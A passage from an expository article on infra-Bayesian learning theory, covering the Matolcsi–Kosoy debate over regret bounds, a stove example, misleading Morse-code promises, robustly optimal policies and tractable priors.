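The problem arises only when the agent's unexplained good luck outweighs the loss from the burn. If some hypothesis accounts for most of the good weather, the remainder is too small to offset that loss. The hypotheses mentioned earlier, which limit the average loss from unrelated events, serve this purpose. With a true limit of 4.5, the agent could no longer touch the stove every day, because it would lose 5 by doing so.

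As described earlier, Matolcsi found no suitable period for the average, since a lifetime average depends on the discount factor and a limit over a fixed period can fail. For example, a limit may require at least 35 good observations in any 100 consecutive rounds. This limit eventually fails if the environment starts with one good observation and then alternates between runs of bad and good observations, each twice as long as the last. The only hypotheses that remain true put no limit on other events, so the agent may touch the stove again.

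Another candidate hypothesis limits the share of bad observations from the first round to the present, and requires this limit to hold at every round. In the environment with doubling spells, that share never exceeds two thirds. The rule doesn't depend on the agent's lifetime, but it requires a count that can grow without limit, so Kosoy's theorem about finite-state hypotheses doesn't cover it. The limit is also too loose. For a long-lived agent, bad observations make up about 50 per cent of the discounted total in this environment. If each bad observation carries a loss of 10, the rule guarantees a loss of at most 6.67 per round when the actual loss is about 5, and the difference is more than enough to offset the loss from a burn. Some other way of averaging might give a tighter limit, so the argument about time frames doesn't prove impossibility, but a designer would have to find limits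 that suit every way luck can vary.

Lanzani's economics paper *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* describes an agent whose pessimism changes with experience. The agent has a prior over several models but fears that the true one is missing. This fear fades if a model explains past observations well. Depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes the agent dissatisfied, it may end up maximising expected utility or planning for the worst case. By contrast, an infra-Bayesian agent can change which hypotheses it relies on, but the credal sets in each hypothesis stay as wide as they were. Lanzani's approach wouldn't obviously help with the stove, because unexplained good luck is also a sign that the agent's models fit badly. The approach can also make the agent's behaviour cycle.

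### Messages that mislead

An agent that follows the optimal policy for its prior avoids some of these mistakes. Suppose an ordinary Bayesian agent is certain that its actions don't affect its observations, and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence a positive probability. Then its optimal policy never plays Y, because replacing Y with X after any history would lower the expected loss.

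Without that certainty, a bad prior can mislead the agent for a large part of its life. In Matolcsi's example, a bad observation carries a loss of 10 and playing Y a loss of 1, as before. The agent thinks Y might make good observations more likely, but its experiments show no effect. Then the observations spell out a message in Morse code promising 1,000 good observations if the agent plays Y until round 1,000. The agent does so, but the promised observations don't come. The next message promises 10,000 good observations for playing Y until round 10,000, and later messages continue in the same way.

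The agent keeps complying if its prior gives enough weight to hypotheses under which such promises are true, and very little to any others that would produce the messages. Suppose each message raises the probability of a true promise to one half. In round t, the agent pays 1 now for an even chance of saving 10 at about round 10t. With a discount factor of γ, this is worthwhile as long as

½ · 10 · γ^(9t) > 1.

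For γ close to 1, the condition holds until t is about 0.18/(1 − γ), or 18 per cent of the agent's expected lifetime, however long that is. Each promise concerns a fixed number of rounds, so none of the hypotheses contains a trap and the class is learnable. The agent fails because the class doesn't include the environment that sends false messages.

An infra-Bayesian agent can have the same problem. Its prior might favour hypotheses that require nature to both send the messages and keep the promises, with no comparable weight on hypotheses that require only the messages. If nature could choose any observations, it would make them all bad, so the agent concludes that nature has to send the messages. Given its prior, the agent also concludes that nature has to keep the promises.

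A prior that favours simple hypotheses may prevent this, because a rule that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of the message is about as simple as one that rewards obeying it. But such a prior might help an ordinary Bayesian agent just as much. The theorem on the even bits suggests that it does for prediction, though Matolcsi considers the question open for an agent that can win large rewards later.

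### Is the agent just exploring?

In the comments on Matolcsi's analysis, Kosoy replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, because it can only test hypotheses under which touching the stove is sometimes good by touching it. This looks foolish only because we already know the answer. People who experimented with chemicals may also have looked foolish, but their work led to fertilisers, medicines and plastics.

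Matolcsi answered that the agent in the example has finished exploring, since the stove has already burned it many times. It is strange for the agent to lose its protection because of unrelated good luck, even if that turns out to be unavoidable.

In the stove example, the regret bound permits the agent to touch the stove every day. Exploration can justify occasional burns but not daily ones. The simple strategy for infra-bandits, by contrast, experiments less and less often.

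Kosoy agreed that the regret bound doesn't rule this out, but argued that natural algorithms wouldn't do it. An optimistic algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the observations so far and follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis. It would touch the stove only if the optimal policy for some plausible hypothesis included doing so.

IUCB, Kosoy's algorithm for linear bandits, supports this reply. It chooses the action with the best worst case under its current hypothesis. The loss is at most 10 for keeping away from the stove and up to 11 for touching it, so IUCB keeps away however good the weather is. The reply is less convincing for E2D, the algorithm behind the 2025 bounds. Suppose the stove hypothesis is the only one in its class, and an accurate estimator predicts a loss of 4 from other events. The predicted loss is then 4 for keeping away and 5 for touching. Both are better than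 the guaranteed 10, so the quantity that E2D minimises is zero for either action, and E2D can choose either. A rule for breaking ties would settle this case, but the regret bound doesn't require one.

### A stronger demand that did not work

Kosoy's reply assumes that the algorithm follows a reasonable optimal policy, but a hypothesis can have several optimal policies, some of them silly. Suppose a bad observation adds a loss of 1, action a adds no loss and action b adds a loss of 0.1. Under the vacuous hypothesis, an agent that always plays a loses at most 1 per round. So does an agent that plays b right after each good observation and a otherwise, because each good observation avoids a loss of 1 and leads to an extra loss of only 0.1. Both policies are optimal in the worst case, but the second needlessly loses 0.1 after each good observation.

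To exclude the second policy, Kosoy proposed robustly optimal policies. A policy is robustly optimal if it is a limit of policies that are optimal when a little random noise is added to the hypothesis, as the noise goes to zero. With noise, good observations sometimes occur whatever nature does, so the agent does worse if it plays b after them. Only the policy of always playing a is robustly optimal. Game theorists use a similar method to eliminate unreasonable equilibria, in which they assume that players occasionally make mistakes.

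Kosoy proposed requiring a learning algorithm to converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis, which would be a stronger condition than low regret. Kosoy also conjectured that the best robust policy for a prior would meet this condition whenever any policy could.

Kosoy then withdrew this version because "the true hypothesis" need not be unique. In the two-crop example, rye is optimal under the farmer's hypothesis and barley is optimal under the neighbour's more specific one. Both hypotheses can be true, and no policy is optimal for both.

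A weaker requirement is that the algorithm converge to a robustly optimal policy for some refinement of each true hypothesis. This doesn't guarantee low regret, so it would have to be imposed in addition to low regret. It also doesn't exclude the silly policy, because one refinement of the vacuous hypothesis is that, after a good observation, b leads to another good one and a leads to a bad one. Under that refinement, it is right to play b after good observations.

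The way out would be a hypothesis under which observations don't depend on the agent's actions. Always playing a would then be the only robustly optimal policy for this hypothesis and all its refinements. But the usual hypotheses with hidden states can't express this, because nature's choices can depend on everything that has happened. Expressing it would require hiding some information from nature as well as from the agent. Kosoy was not sure that the demand would be consistent even then. It might be if the agent could randomise in a way that nature could never observe, but the theory could then no longer represent problems like Newcomb's.

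Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never be sure that touching the stove is pointless. The burn is certain, but doing so might still have some good effect elsewhere, so the agent has to keep checking. An agent that knew its environment perfectly wouldn't need to check, but it would also never be pleasantly surprised. The uncertainty is a good reason to keep exploring at a falling rate, but it doesn't justify the daily burns that the regret bound permits. The objection therefore holds against low regret as a complete description of good behaviour, though not against every algorithm that achieves it.

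### A prior that is both rich and tractable

The slack would matter less if the agent had enough hypotheses to explain nearly all its good luck. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can say how many are enough, and points out that an agent general enough for the real world needs a great many, and that having so many slows learning. Partial hypotheses may make it easier to find a suitable prior, but this isn't obvious.

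Kosoy finds it natural to assume that some prior is both rich enough for the real world and tractable, meaning that an agent can compute with it in a reasonable time. One argument is that a version of Solomonoff's prior restricted to programs with limited running time almost works. It is intractable only because some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Kosoy regards this as a complicated obstacle that a slightly different prior might avoid. Another argument is that deep learning succeeds in many domains with simple algorithms, which probably has a mathematical explanation in terms of such a prior. Kosoy adds that an agent could consider more hypotheses by representing them symbolically, as people seem to do.

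Two months later, Kosoy's own survey, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), described a gap between rich priors and tractable ones. Limits on running time make Solomonoff's prior computable, but usually still intractable. Polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the optimal policy for some other priors, such as those over Markov decision processes with few states or a simple linear structure. But these priors can't capture sophisticated models of the real world, usually don't favour simple hypotheses, and exclude traps. If traps are possible, even approximating the optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

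The evidence from deep learning has grown stronger since 2023, as AI systems have become much more capable. It suggests that some efficient method learns well in the kinds of environments people care about, but it doesn't identify a prior or show that the method has low regret against a class of partial hypotheses.

The inaccuracy bound for Appel and Kosoy's prediction market grows only with the logarithm of the class size, which partly addresses the worry about large classes. But the number of bets the agent must compute each round grows in proportion to the class size.
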